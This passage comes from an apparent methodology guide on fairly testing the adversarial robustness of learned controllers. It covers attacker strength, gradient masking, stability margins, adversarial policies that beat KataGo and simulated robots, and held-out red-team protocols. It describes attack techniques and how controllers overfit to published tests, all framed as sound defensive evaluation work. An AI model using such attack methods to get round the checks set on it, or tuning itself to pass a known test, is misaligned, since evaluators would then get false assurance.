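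The argument for giving each method equal resources is that a tester can't otherwise attribute a difference in performance to the mechanism. One objection is that the same conditions usually suit some methods better than others. In Henderson and colleagues' experiments, PPO would have performed very badly with a shared network size. Chen and colleagues let one method, RFQI, keep its own rule for choosing the final controller, arguing that RFQI would fail under the common rule. Buyers also want to know how well each method performs when an expert tunes it, and an expert would not accept settings chosen for a rival method.

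Chen and colleagues used both designs. In their main benchmark, each method follows its own recipe. On the humanoid and the drawer, the methods share a base algorithm and get the same amount of training, so that the comparison is "between mechanisms rather than between releases".

A claim about a robustness mechanism should be tested first with equal resources, meaning the same information, training steps and tuning trials, with each method free to choose its own settings within those limits. This answers most of the objection, since PPO could then have kept its small network. A comparison of best recipes suits the decision about which controller to install, and it should report the resources each recipe used. If a candidate wins with its own recipe and ties on equal resources, it may still be the right one to install, but the results don't show that its mechanism caused the win.

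## When are two controllers under equal pressure?

A matched baseline makes two controllers comparable before the test begins, but the attack can still favour one of them. Write $W$ for a controller's return under the strongest possible attack and $g$ for the amount by which the actual attacker misses it, so that the measured score is $W+g$. The candidate's measured lead over the baseline is then

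$$(W_{\text{cand}}+g_{\text{cand}})-(W_{\text{base}}+g_{\text{base}})=(W_{\text{cand}}-W_{\text{base}})+(g_{\text{cand}}-g_{\text{base}}).$$

The tester wants to know $W_{\text{cand}}-W_{\text{base}}$, the difference between the two controllers' worst-case scores. The reported lead equals this difference only if the attacker gets equally close to both worst cases. If the attacker misses the baseline's worst case by 100 points and the candidate's by 600, the reported lead is 500 points too large.

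"Equal pressure" can mean four different things, and none of them removes this error automatically.

| What the tester holds equal | What the comparison measures | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded perturbations | Performance under one fixed list of disturbances | The list came from attacking one of the two controllers |
| The budget | Return under the best attack found within a shared limit | The attacker suits one controller better |
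| The search effort | What a given amount of attacking achieves | One controller's weaknesses are as bad but harder to find |
| The failure | The smallest perturbation that makes each controller fail | The controllers are weak against different kinds of perturbation |

### Replayed attacks

Recorded perturbations are fair when they have nothing to do with either controller. A weather file qualifies, and so does noise from a fixed random seed. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library that runs attacks against defences, computes the seed for episode $\ell$ of an experiment with seed $s$ as

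$$s_{\text{ep}}=(10007\,s+\ell)\bmod 2^{31},$$

so every controller meets the same series of random draws. A shared seed does not equalise an attack that the program computes during the run. PGD derives its false readings from the controller's own network, so two controllers with the same seed still receive different readings.

Replaying an attack found against one controller makes the other look more robust than it is. Suppose a baseline and a candidate each compute a motor command by adding up Hopper's 11 readings, every one with a weight of $+1$ or $-1$. If an attack can change each reading by at most $\epsilon$, the worst attack on either controller moves every reading in the direction of its weight and shifts the command by $11\epsilon$, so the two are equally vulnerable. But if their weights agree on seven readings and differ on four, the worst attack on the baseline shifts the candidate's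 command by only $7\epsilon-4\epsilon=3\epsilon$, and the candidate looks nearly four times as robust because the attack was found against the baseline.

Feedback makes this worse because the two robots are in different postures after a few steps. An error timed for the baseline's landing may then reach the candidate in mid-air.

An attack can lose force when it is computed on a different controller from the one it targets. Snooping, which runs the MAD attack on an imitation of the controller, gives some idea of how much. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, plain PPO on Ant normally scored 5,687. The MAD attack reduced the score to 1,759 when computed on the controller itself, but only to 3,668 when computed on the imitation. On HalfCheetah, the two versions did about equal damage, reducing the score to 1,836 and 1,637 respectively. An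 attack recorded from a rival controller will probably lose more force, because a rival resembles the target less than an imitation does, and a recording can't compute a new false reading at every step as Snooping does.

Replaying an attack recorded against the baseline can still show that the candidate is weak. If the candidate fails, the failure is real, and an attack built for it should do at least as much harm. If the candidate survives, the tester has learned little. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore insist on adaptive attacks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences for image classifiers, and consider tests without such attacks of very limited use.

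### Equal budgets, unequal attackers

A budget limits what the attacker may do, but doesn't ensure that the attacker finds the worst perturbation the budget allows. The SA-RL paper gives a clear example on HalfCheetah, with $\epsilon=0.15$ throughout. One controller is PPO with a memory of past readings and no robustness training. The other is a version of ATLA that trained against an adversary and has no memory.

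| Attack on HalfCheetah | PPO with memory | ATLA without memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,609 | 5,417 |
| Robust Sarsa | 2,899 | 2,170 |
| SA-RL | −886 | 2,709 |

Testing with Robust Sarsa alone suggests that a memory protects a controller better than adversarial training does, but under SA-RL the controller with the memory runs backwards. The Robust Sarsa ranking was always uncertain, because both controllers' returns varied by about 2,000 points between episodes, compared with less than 100 under SA-RL.

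An attacker can also exaggerate a real advantage. Sun and colleagues compared SA-PPO with the strongest version of ATLA on the same robot and with the same budget. ATLA led by 2,030 points under SA-RL, the attack it had trained against, and by 64 points under PA-AD.

Two controllers facing an identical attacker are not necessarily under equal pressure. A controller with a memory responds to a series of readings, so an attacker that sees only the present state lacks some of the information that determines the controller's response. The SA-RL paper therefore gave the attacker a memory whenever the controller had one. It also chose the attacker's learning rates separately for each controller, from 0.3 to 3 times a reference value. For ATLA, the reference was the learning rate of the adversary used in training. For controllers trained without an adversary, it was the controller's own learning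 rate. This rule may favour either ATLA or the other controllers, because ATLA's attacker starts from settings that are known to work but that ATLA also learned to withstand.

### 2,328 attackers per controller

Researchers can try a great many settings instead of guessing good ones, as Andam and colleagues did in September 2026 for eight training methods on three simulated robots. They used three attacks that have to learn about each controller from scratch, and trained every attacker with three random seeds.

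| Attack | Settings | Attackers | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |
| Total for one method on one robot | 776 | 2,328 | 1,382 |

They scored each attack over 1,000 episodes. Earlier studies, by their count, used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. The whole sweep took 33,168 CPU-hours, nearly four years of processor time, while training each controller took 2 to 3.25 hours.

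Extra attackers raise the chance of finding a controller's weakness. Suppose only 1% of settings produce a strong attack on a certain controller. Thirty settings drawn at random include at least one of them 26% of the time, 216 settings 89% of the time, and 776 settings almost always. If 10% of settings work against a rival, thirty draws succeed 96% of the time. The same effort then nearly always exposes the rival but usually misses the first controller's weakness, even if the two are equally fragile. Equal search effort is therefore fair only when it is enough to find the harder target's weaknesses.

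The results for two methods on HalfCheetah show how much still depends on the type of attack. Radial trains a controller on the worst commands that any permitted false reading could produce, and Radial + SA adds the penalty from SA-PPO. RaC-Radial, which Andam and colleagues introduced, limits how much an attack may reduce the return and adjusts the weight of the robustness term during training to meet that limit. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

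| Attack on HalfCheetah | Radial + SA | RaC-Radial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,272 ± 143 | 5,902.8 ± 54 |
| Robust Sarsa | 4,613.6 ± 130 | 4,680.6 ± 74 |
| SA-RL | 4,620.3 ± 137 | 3,727.8 ± 1,195 |
| PA-AD | 4,780 ± 475 | 4,510 ± 1,511 |
| Lowest of the three attacks | 4,613.6 | 3,727.8 |

RaC-Radial scores 67 points higher under Robust Sarsa and 893 lower under SA-RL. The 67 points are less than one standard deviation of either controller's returns, but each score is an average of 1,000 episodes, so luck in the episodes probably explains neither gap. However, the table includes only one trained controller per method, picked after a preliminary screening. Another training run could easily move a score by 67 points, so it would be reasonable to call the Robust Sarsa result a tie. The SA-RL result is more serious, and the large spread in returns suggests that the attack ruins some of RaC-Radial's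 episodes and leaves others nearly intact.

On Walker2d, the ranking also changed with the attack. RaC-SA, which applies the automatic weight to SA-PPO's penalty, led RaC-Radial by 9 points under Robust Sarsa but trailed it by 979 under SA-RL.

No attack was strongest against every controller. Across the 24 combinations of method and robot, Robust Sarsa produced the lowest score 13 times, SA-RL 8 times and PA-AD 3 times. PA-AD did so rarely even though it is optimal in theory and used two-thirds of the computing time. Many of Robust Sarsa's wins were narrow, but a tester who had put the whole budget into PA-AD would have missed the lowest score for 21 of the 24 controllers.

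One sign that the search has gone far enough is that different attacks reach similar scores. For RaC-SA on HalfCheetah, the three attacks ended within 30 points of one another, so they may all be close to the true worst case. For RaC-Radial they ended 953 points apart, so at least two of them fell well short. In a sweep, a tester can draw random subsets of the attackers and plot the lowest score against the size of the subset, which is equivalent to adding steps to a gradient attack. If the curve is still falling for one controller and flat for the other, the comparison isn't finished. The best attackers' settings should also lie well inside the range searched, as with the tuning of a baseline.

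### The smallest perturbation that causes failure

Instead of fixing the budget and measuring the damage, a tester can fix the damage and measure the budget. Choose a return $J_{\text{fail}}$ below which the controller counts as having failed, and find

$$\epsilon^*(\pi)=\inf\{\epsilon : J_{\text{wc}}(\pi,\epsilon)<J_{\text{fail}}\},$$

where $J_{\text{wc}}(\pi,\epsilon)$ is the worst-case return within the budget $\epsilon$. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, divides gradient attacks along this line, into those that work within a budget and those that look for a minimal perturbation. With an attacker of the first kind, the tester can raise or lower the budget until the controller only just fails. $J_{\text{fail}}$ should be the same number for both controllers. If it were half of each one's normal score, a controller with a low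 normal score would have an easier test.

Control engineers have long compared controllers this way, using stability margins. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, multiply the loop's response by a factor and ask how far the factor can move from 1 before the loop becomes unstable. In their example, a process with transfer function $1/(s^3+10s^2+10s+10)$ has a controller that multiplies the error by 25. If the real process responds $g$ times as strongly as the model, the characteristic polynomial of the closed loop is

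$$s^3+10s^2+10s+10+25g.$$

A cubic with positive coefficients is stable if the product of its two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. Here that means $100>10+25g$, so the gain margin is 3.6. The phase margin, the allowable lag in the response, is 29.1 degrees at 1.78 radians per second, which corresponds to a delay of about 0.29 seconds. Engineers can calculate these margins exactly for a linear loop, so the comparison does not depend on an attacker's skill.

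Testers can rarely calculate stability margins for a neural network, but they can measure some of them directly. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) recommends the delay margin, because a tester can add delay to a loop until it becomes unstable, whatever controller it uses. The gain margin can be measured in the same way, but the phase margin is hard to test on a nonlinear system.

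*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) measured margins for a classical controller, LQI, and four learned ones on a simulated chemical reactor. LQI had a gain margin of 40, while the learned controllers had gain margins between 1.83 and 2.51. LQI was the slowest, with a rise time of 3.9 seconds compared with 0.6 to 2.3 seconds for the learned controllers, so some of its advantage may come from its slower response. Among the learned controllers, TD3 had the largest gain margin and DDPG the largest delay margin, so their ranking depends on the kind of perturbation.

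Combined perturbations are a danger for linear loops too. Seiler and colleagues construct a loop that tolerates a gain anywhere between 0.2 and 2.1, or a phase shift of up to 45 degrees, but becomes unstable under a small change in both together. They warn that automated design is especially likely to produce such loops, because an optimiser with many free parameters can improve both margins while making the combination worse. Their remedy, the disk margin, varies gain and phase at once through a complex factor

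$$f=\frac{1+\delta/2}{1-\delta/2},\qquad |\delta|<\alpha.$$

The margin is the largest $\alpha$ for which the loop stays stable. With a margin of $2/3$, the loop stays stable under gain changes from half to double, phase shifts up to about 37 degrees, and a disk of combined gain and phase changes.

A controller can perform well and still have a poor margin. *React to Surprises* (2025) uses a well-known example in which the controller with the lowest possible average cost has gain and phase margins that shrink towards zero as the noise and one of the cost weights increase. Reward training also minimises an average cost, so a high score in normal operation can't be used in place of a margin. A margin calculated for a simplified linear model can't be used as the learned controller's margin either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) reports a robustness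 figure of 0.7917 for a linear benchmark, but does not treat it as a certified margin for the learned controller.

For a learned controller, the measured $\epsilon^*$ also depends on how well the attacker searches. The tester finds a perturbation that causes failure, but a smaller one may exist, so a poor search makes the margin look too large. The full curve of return against budget is more informative than a single budget or a single margin, because two controllers' curves can cross. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until the attack always succeeds. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the true worst-case return can't rise as the budget grows, and if the measured return does rise, the attack has missed a more damaging perturbation.

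### How adaptive attacks overturned published defences

Researchers on image classification discovered the problem of unequal attackers when new attacks broke proposed defences. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), early work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting manipulated images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven worked mainly by making gradients useless to the attacker, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

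Developers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got around all 13 defences they studied. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used well-known tools.

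Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks too strong. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) assembled attacks automatically from reusable parts and tested them on 24 defences. For 10 of them it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and for the rest it did about as well or better. The AI agents in *Claudini* go further by writing new attacks on language models. Tailoring an attack to each controller should therefore take less work, which gives testers less reason to reuse an old one unchanged.

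Adversarial training has worked best in image classification, though *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that its protection doesn't extend to other kinds of perturbation. For controllers, someone who gains from finding a failure should attack the candidate, because a developer who has spent months on it will naturally try harder to break the baseline.

### Gradient masking

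Most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke relied on gradient masking, which stops the gradient from pointing the attacker towards harmful inputs but doesn't remove those inputs. Suppose the controller for the cart and pole rounds the angle to the nearest degree. A tiny change in the angle almost never alters the command, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. The test shows no damage, even though a reading that is wrong by one degree still produces the wrong push.

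Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes and give a way round each. The middle column translates them to controllers.

| Cause | How it could arise in a controller | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong gradients | A step that rounds the readings | Keeps the rounding when computing the command, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| Random gradients | A filter that adds fresh noise to every reading | Averages the gradient over many draws of the noise |
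| Vanishing or exploding gradients | An optimiser that runs many steps inside the controller | Rewrites the input so that the gradient need not pass through all the steps |

Masking can arise by accident, so the tester should look for it even when the developer had no such intention. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single gradient step does more harm than many steps.
- An attack without gradients does more harm than one with them.
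- Random search finds failures that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Even an unlimited budget doesn't make it succeed every time.

RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah shows one of these signs of masking. SA-RL, which uses no gradients from the controller, reduced its score to 3,728, while PA-AD and Robust Sarsa, which do, reduced it only to 4,510 and 4,681. The comparison with PA-AD is stronger evidence because it has the same goal as SA-RL. Masking is one possible explanation, but an attacker that learns by trial and error can also settle on a mediocre strategy. Finding out would require examining the controller's gradients.

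The absence of the five signs doesn't rule out masking either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to treating the signs as a sufficient test, because some cases of masking don't show them.

### Controllers without a usable gradient

Pressure is hardest to equalise when one of the two controllers is not a neural network. A hand-written rule that switches a pump on at a threshold has no useful gradient, and a model predictive controller chooses each command by running an optimiser. If the tester attacks a network with PGD and such a controller with random noise, the network will look worse even if it is more robust. Testing both without gradients favours the network instead, because it excludes the best available attack on it.

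A fair test needs both a shared black-box attack and the strongest attack the tester can tailor to each controller. SA-RL is a natural choice for the shared attack because it only has to run the controller and observe the reward, and the tester can give it the same grid of settings and the same number of simulator steps for both controllers. For the network, the tailored attack might be PA-AD; for the pump, a search for false readings close to the threshold; and for the predictive controller, an attack that uses a copy of its internal model to find readings that lead to a bad plan.

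Each controller's result is its lowest score under either the shared attack or the attacks tailored to it, but the report should show the scores from both. If both kinds of attack put the controllers in the same order, the ranking is fairly reliable. If the predictive controller wins under the shared attack but loses under the tailored ones, the shared attack was too weak against it, and the tailored scores are the ones to believe. If it wins only under the tailored attacks, the tester may have been less inventive with an unfamiliar design, so the comparison remains open until someone who knows predictive control has attacked it.

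A shared black-box attack can still favour some controllers over others. SA-RL works poorly on camera images, as its failure on Pong showed, and Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks without gradients often fail against models with random behaviour. A candidate that adds noise to its own readings may therefore look robust under the shared attack only because the noise disrupts it. Removing the noise and repeating the attack would show whether this has happened.

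### Is a worst-case search unrealistic?

Many engineers object that nobody is attacking their robot. Sensor errors in a factory aren't coordinated, so a controller that fails only under a perfectly coordinated attack may be safe there. Random errors are indeed very unlikely to reproduce such an attack. If the errors in Hopper's 11 readings have random signs, they match a particular harmful pattern about once in 2,048 steps, and a given sequence of ten patterns about once in $10^{33}$ attempts.

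Carlini and colleagues argue that a worst-case search is valuable even without an enemy, because random testing misses rare failures that a strong attacker may find. If a determined search finds no failure, random perturbations within the same limits are unlikely to cause one either. This is a good reason to trust a controller that survives, provided the attacker was strong.

An adversarial test gives a weaker argument for rejecting a controller that fails than for accepting one that passes. Carlini and colleagues think that a model which can't withstand small bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. That may be true of attacks, but it doesn't extend to everyday noise. Plain PPO on Ant kept 93% of its normal score under random noise but ran backwards under the SA-RL attack with the same budget. The SA-RL score would be a very poor guide to the robot's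 behaviour with a cheap sensor.

When a controller fails under attack, the tester should therefore ask whether a similar failure could happen in operation. Seiler and colleagues suggest a similar check for stability margins, in which an engineer inserts the smallest destabilising perturbation into a more detailed simulation and observes the effect. A tester can also restrict the attacker from the start to events that occur in operation, such as gusts, worn motors and late signals, and let it choose only their timing and combination.

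The objection is strongest when robustness reduces normal performance. Carlini and colleagues accept that if attacks are unlikely and mistakes do little harm, any loss of normal performance may be too much. On HalfCheetah without an attack, SA-PPO scores 3,632 and plain PPO scores 7,117. For a robot that nobody will attack and that can fall without hurting anyone, plain PPO is probably the better choice.

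## Do published attacks let developers train to the test?

To repeat a comparison, others need named attackers with public code and a completed specification card. But a developer can then download the attacker and train the candidate against it. In the previous section's notation, the measured score is $W+g$, the true worst case plus the amount by which the attacker misses it. Training against a published attacker is good engineering if it raises $W$. If the controller only learns to withstand that one attacker, $g$ rises instead, and the score improves even though the controller is as fragile as before. A tester who runs only the published attack can't distinguish this overfitting from real robustness.

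### Opponents that win by lying down

The problem showed up early in simulated contests between humanoid robots. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked controllers that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which a controller practises against older versions of its opponent. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and used PPO to train a new opponent against it for 20 million steps. The opponent could only move its own body, whose position the victim observed, and couldn't alter the victim's readings directly.

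In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games. The new one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's readings of the blocker's position with fixed values, the runner won 99% of games against the new blocker, so seeing the blocker had caused the falls. Unusual behavior alone doesn't explain the falls, because a blocker that stayed limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games.

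Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against this blocker, whose win rate fell to about 10%. The retrained runner could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. A second version, trained against both, did better but still lost to the ordinary blocker 57% of the time, about ten percentage points more often than the original runner.

Finally, they froze the retrained runners and ran the same attack on them from scratch. The new blockers won at least as often as the first one had, by lying down and tripping the runner. They also beat the original runner, so it had been vulnerable to tripping all along. A test with only the first blocker would have shown a gain of more than 75 points from retraining, but the fresh attack showed no gain in win rate. Retraining may still have removed one weakness, because the new blockers had to make contact to win.

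### A patched Go program

Poor training could explain why those robots fell, since they were far clumsier than people. It is a less convincing explanation for failures in KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go at a strongly superhuman level. KataGo doesn't control motors, but like the robots it is a policy trained by self-play, and an attacker can influence it only by playing legal moves as its opponent. It can also search ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in "visits".

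In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) first trained an attacker that tricks KataGo into passing too early. A game ends when both players pass, and the attacker is then ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which played about as well as before against normal opponents.

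The patch completely stopped the known attack, but when Wang and colleagues repeated their training procedure against the patched program, they got a different attacker. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo often predicts a win until one move before the capture.

| Attacker and KataGo's search | Attacker's wins, unpatched KataGo | Attacker's wins, patched KataGo |
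|---|---|---|
| Passing trick, no search | 99.9% | 0% |
| Ring capture, no search | 100% | 100% |
| Ring capture, 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 95.7% |

The patch removed one fault completely and left KataGo almost exactly as vulnerable to the other as before. It may also have increased the computation needed to find the next failure. The second attacker used 14% of KataGo's training computation, about a hundred times as much as the first, although part of that went into beating deeper search. Both attackers lose to amateur players, so their wins over KataGo did not come from general skill at Go.

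### Three defences and their fresh attackers

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting some of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which relates distant points directly. For comparison, the original ring attacker had beaten the undefended program in 97% of games at 4,096 visits.

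| Defence | Wins by attackers known beforehand | Wins by new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits (December 2023 version); 56% at 65,536 visits (May 2024 version) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The original attacker never beat the program with Wu's defence, but further training against that program raised the attacker's win rate to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence had. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not involve rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeated positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both kinds of attack to KataGo's training,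 but the May 2024 version still lost most of its games to another ring attack.

In the nine-round defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker until its results levelled off. Tseng and colleagues then froze it and trained the attacker further. The final KataGo beat all earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker, trained after the last defence, won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

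They also trained a validation attacker that had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo and took no part in the rounds. Using under 5% of the defended program's training computation, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The ninth attacker, from the familiar line, did far better against sixteen times as much search, so judging by the validation attacker alone would overstate the program's safety at 4,096 visits. A held-out attacker should therefore supplement the familiar ones, not replace them.

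A fresh attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did relatively poorly against the versions of KataGo they trained on, and a team that stopped after any of those rounds might have announced that its defence worked. But the ninth attacker beat every earlier version, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three weak attackers had got stuck in training. Developers can check for this mistake with little effort by running the newest attacker against all the older controllers.

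Results outside Go are similar. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked controllers for the video game StarCraft II and found that simple retraining gave poor protection and robustness collapsed against retrained attackers.

### KataGo since then

In March 2026, in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu called the ring problem "still unsolved" as a matter of research. KataGo now correctly judges most of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training contains many more examples. Wu thinks the remaining failures occur because the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups of stones but fail for rings. There are too many combinations of ring size, interior space and surrounding groups to cover by adding examples, whereas people usually grasp the idea after a few.

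KataGo's public training log lists strong new networks from March and April 2026. The log rates networks by their games against other KataGo networks, which may not reveal a weakness that they all share. Matches against strong human players don't settle whether such a weakness exists either. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start and beat KataGo by two games to one. The Korea Times, in *Humans strike back* (2026), called this the first official series win over KataGo under that handicap. Yet one of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert who had learned the ring strategy from game records, gave another top program a nine-stone head start and won.

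### What can stay public

In the robot and Go experiments, the attack method was known. Gleave and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each used the same procedure before and after retraining, and only the trained attacker was new. For attacks that learn about each controller, a tester can therefore publish the algorithm, settings and budget, as long as someone trains a new attacker against the final, frozen controller. Keeping the trained attackers private matters more, because a developer can train a controller to beat those with little computation. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation compared with finding a new one. Over their nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences.

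A developer can also train against the attack method itself by running it throughout training. ATLA does this with SA-RL, and ATLA's lead over SA-PPO nearly disappeared under PA-AD. Retraining SA-RL on the finished controller doesn't correct for that, so a tester also needs methods that the developer hasn't trained against.

Fixed schedules need more secrecy because they don't adapt. A developer who knows that a wastewater test contains two specific storms can tune the controller to them. The tester can publish the rule that generates the storms and hold back the ones used for scoring. For a robot whose motors weaken and recover in a cycle, the public schedule might have a period of 500 steps, while the held-out schedules might have periods of 130 or 900 steps and different starting phases. A new random seed is enough only when most of the test's difficulty comes from the random draws.

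### One round of a held-out test

The steps below combine these remedies. They assume that the red team and the developer have registered a plan before testing.

1. The red team divides its attackers and schedules into a public set and a held-out set. The developer may train on the public set as much as they like.
2. The developer freezes the candidate and hands over its weights and code. The baseline's developer does the same.
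3. The red team runs the held-out schedules on both controllers.
4. It then trains fresh attackers on each frozen controller, with the same range of settings and the same search effort, and includes the public methods.
5. The developers receive only a coarse score and have a fixed number of submissions.
6. After the last submission, the red team publishes the held-out schedules, the trained attackers and recordings of the failures.
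7. The published attacks join the public set, and the red team prepares new ones for the next round.

Any change to the controller after step 2, even a small repair, starts another round. Wang and colleagues' patch, a single rule about passing, made their existing attacker useless as a test.

Step 4 should cover several rounds of attack, with the controller frozen throughout. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) measures robustness this way for strategies written by language models. An attacker revises its strategy each round against a fixed target, and the evaluation scores the target on its worst round. The worst round may not be the last, as the weak attackers in the Go experiment showed.

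The computation needed for a successful attack is worth reporting. Tseng and colleagues count a program as more robust if training an attacker to beat it takes more computation. By this measure, the nine-round defence had mixed results. At 256 visits, the validation attacker was winning over 60% of games after 500 days of processing on one graphics chip, less computation than the original attacker needed to learn to beat the undefended program. At 4,096 visits, it was winning only 4% of games after 1,401 days.

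### Why submissions need a limit

Every score from a secret test reveals something about its contents. Suppose the red team holds $n$ schedules, drawn independently from a wide population, and reports the share of them that a controller survives. If a report can take $m$ different values, the developer's second submission can depend on the first report in at most $m$ ways, the third on the first two in $m^2$ ways, and so on. After $k$ submissions, the number of controllers the developer could have arrived at is no more than

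$$M=1+m+m^2+\cdots+m^{k-1}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then guarantees with 95% probability that the score of every one of these controllers is within

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40M)}{2n}}$$

of its true survival rate over the whole population. With 1,000 schedules, the guarantee weakens quickly as submissions accumulate:

| Submissions | Largest error, score to the nearest per cent | Largest error, pass or fail only |
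|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 11 points | 6 points |
| 50 | 34 points | 14 points |

These are worst cases, and a developer who isn't trying to extract the schedules will probably overfit much less. The table still supports allowing few submissions and reporting little detail until the end. Telling the developer which schedules caused failures would reveal far more than reporting a single percentage. Attackers that train afresh on each submission are harder to overfit to, but the calculation doesn't cover them because they change with the controller.

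The submission limit has to apply to each developer, not just each account, so ten variants that a company enters under ten names count as ten submissions. The baseline needs the same limit as the candidate, since a developer who may revise only one controller will improve only that one.

### Separate people for attack and defence

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they trained attackers to do so. Developers tend to test a system under conditions like those they trained it for, while an outside team starts without the developers' assumptions.

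Independent attackers should still know the controller well. Tseng and colleagues discussed KataGo's adversarial training with Wu, and such conversations help the attackers without weakening the test. The red team should get the frozen controller and an explanation of how its defence works, but the developer should learn nothing about the held-out attacks until scoring is over.

A laboratory too small for two teams can use a partial substitute from the nine-round experiment, in which Tseng and colleagues ran both sides but kept their validation attacker out of the rounds. This prevents the defence from training on that attacker, but the same people could still overlook the same kind of failure on both sides.

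A red team that is hostile to the candidate can make a comparison as misleading as a friendly one can. If the attackers earn credit only for breaking the candidate, they will work harder on it than on the baseline, so they should get the same credit for breaking either controller. For black-box attacks, someone outside the team can label the two controllers A and B to hide which is which. This usually won't work for white-box attacks, because the attackers can see in the code which controller has the added mechanism.

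### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check a test while it is secret. A schedule may contain a bug, such as a sensor error that the program never applies, or the red team may quietly drop an attack that makes a controller it favours look bad. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that in practice changes whenever the file does, prevents some of this. The red team publishes the hash of its held-out files before the first submission and the files themselves after scoring, so anyone can confirm that they match. The files should include some random characters, because otherwise a developer could guess a short schedule and test the guess against the hash.

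The hash can't prove that the red team chose its schedules fairly, or that nobody leaked them. An auditor with early access could check whether the choice was fair. Publication after scoring also lets other laboratories replay the failures and find bugs, so a test that stays secret permanently deserves much less trust. If the controller already runs real machines, the red team should give the developer time to repair it before publishing a working attack.

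Changing the attacks every round also makes scores from different years hard to compare. The best remedy is to keep the old controllers and test each new attacker on them, as Tseng and colleagues did when they played their attackers against every version of KataGo. A fall in the candidate's score means little if the old baseline's score falls by the same amount under the new attacker. The original public attack is still useful as a fixed reference, but a good score against it is not evidence of robustness.

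Held-out attacks from a familiar family may add little, which is the most important objection for a tester's budget. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that two of its training methods produced players that withstood two kinds of attack. The attacks and the training methods all use the paper's own technique, rational policy gradient, so the players might do worse against an attacker built on a different principle.

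The Go results partly answer this objection. Ring attacks were already the most familiar kind, yet new ones still beat every defence because what KataGo learned about some rings didn't carry over to others. A familiar held-out attack is therefore worth running first, since it takes few resources and a failure under it is decisive. If the controller survives, the tester has learned only about that family of attacks, and more attackers of the same kind would add little. It is then better to use the remaining resources on an attacker with a different objective, point of entry or starting point. Tseng and colleagues started two of their attackers from an early version that didn't yet use rings, hoping to find something new. One found the two-stone gift, and the other went back to rings.

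## Which scores and how many runs support a conclusion?

A finished test produces thousands of episode returns across controllers, attackers, budgets and random seeds. To compare the candidate with its baseline, a tester has to summarize these returns in a few scores, and the choice of scores can change which controller ranks higher.

### Six scores and what they hide

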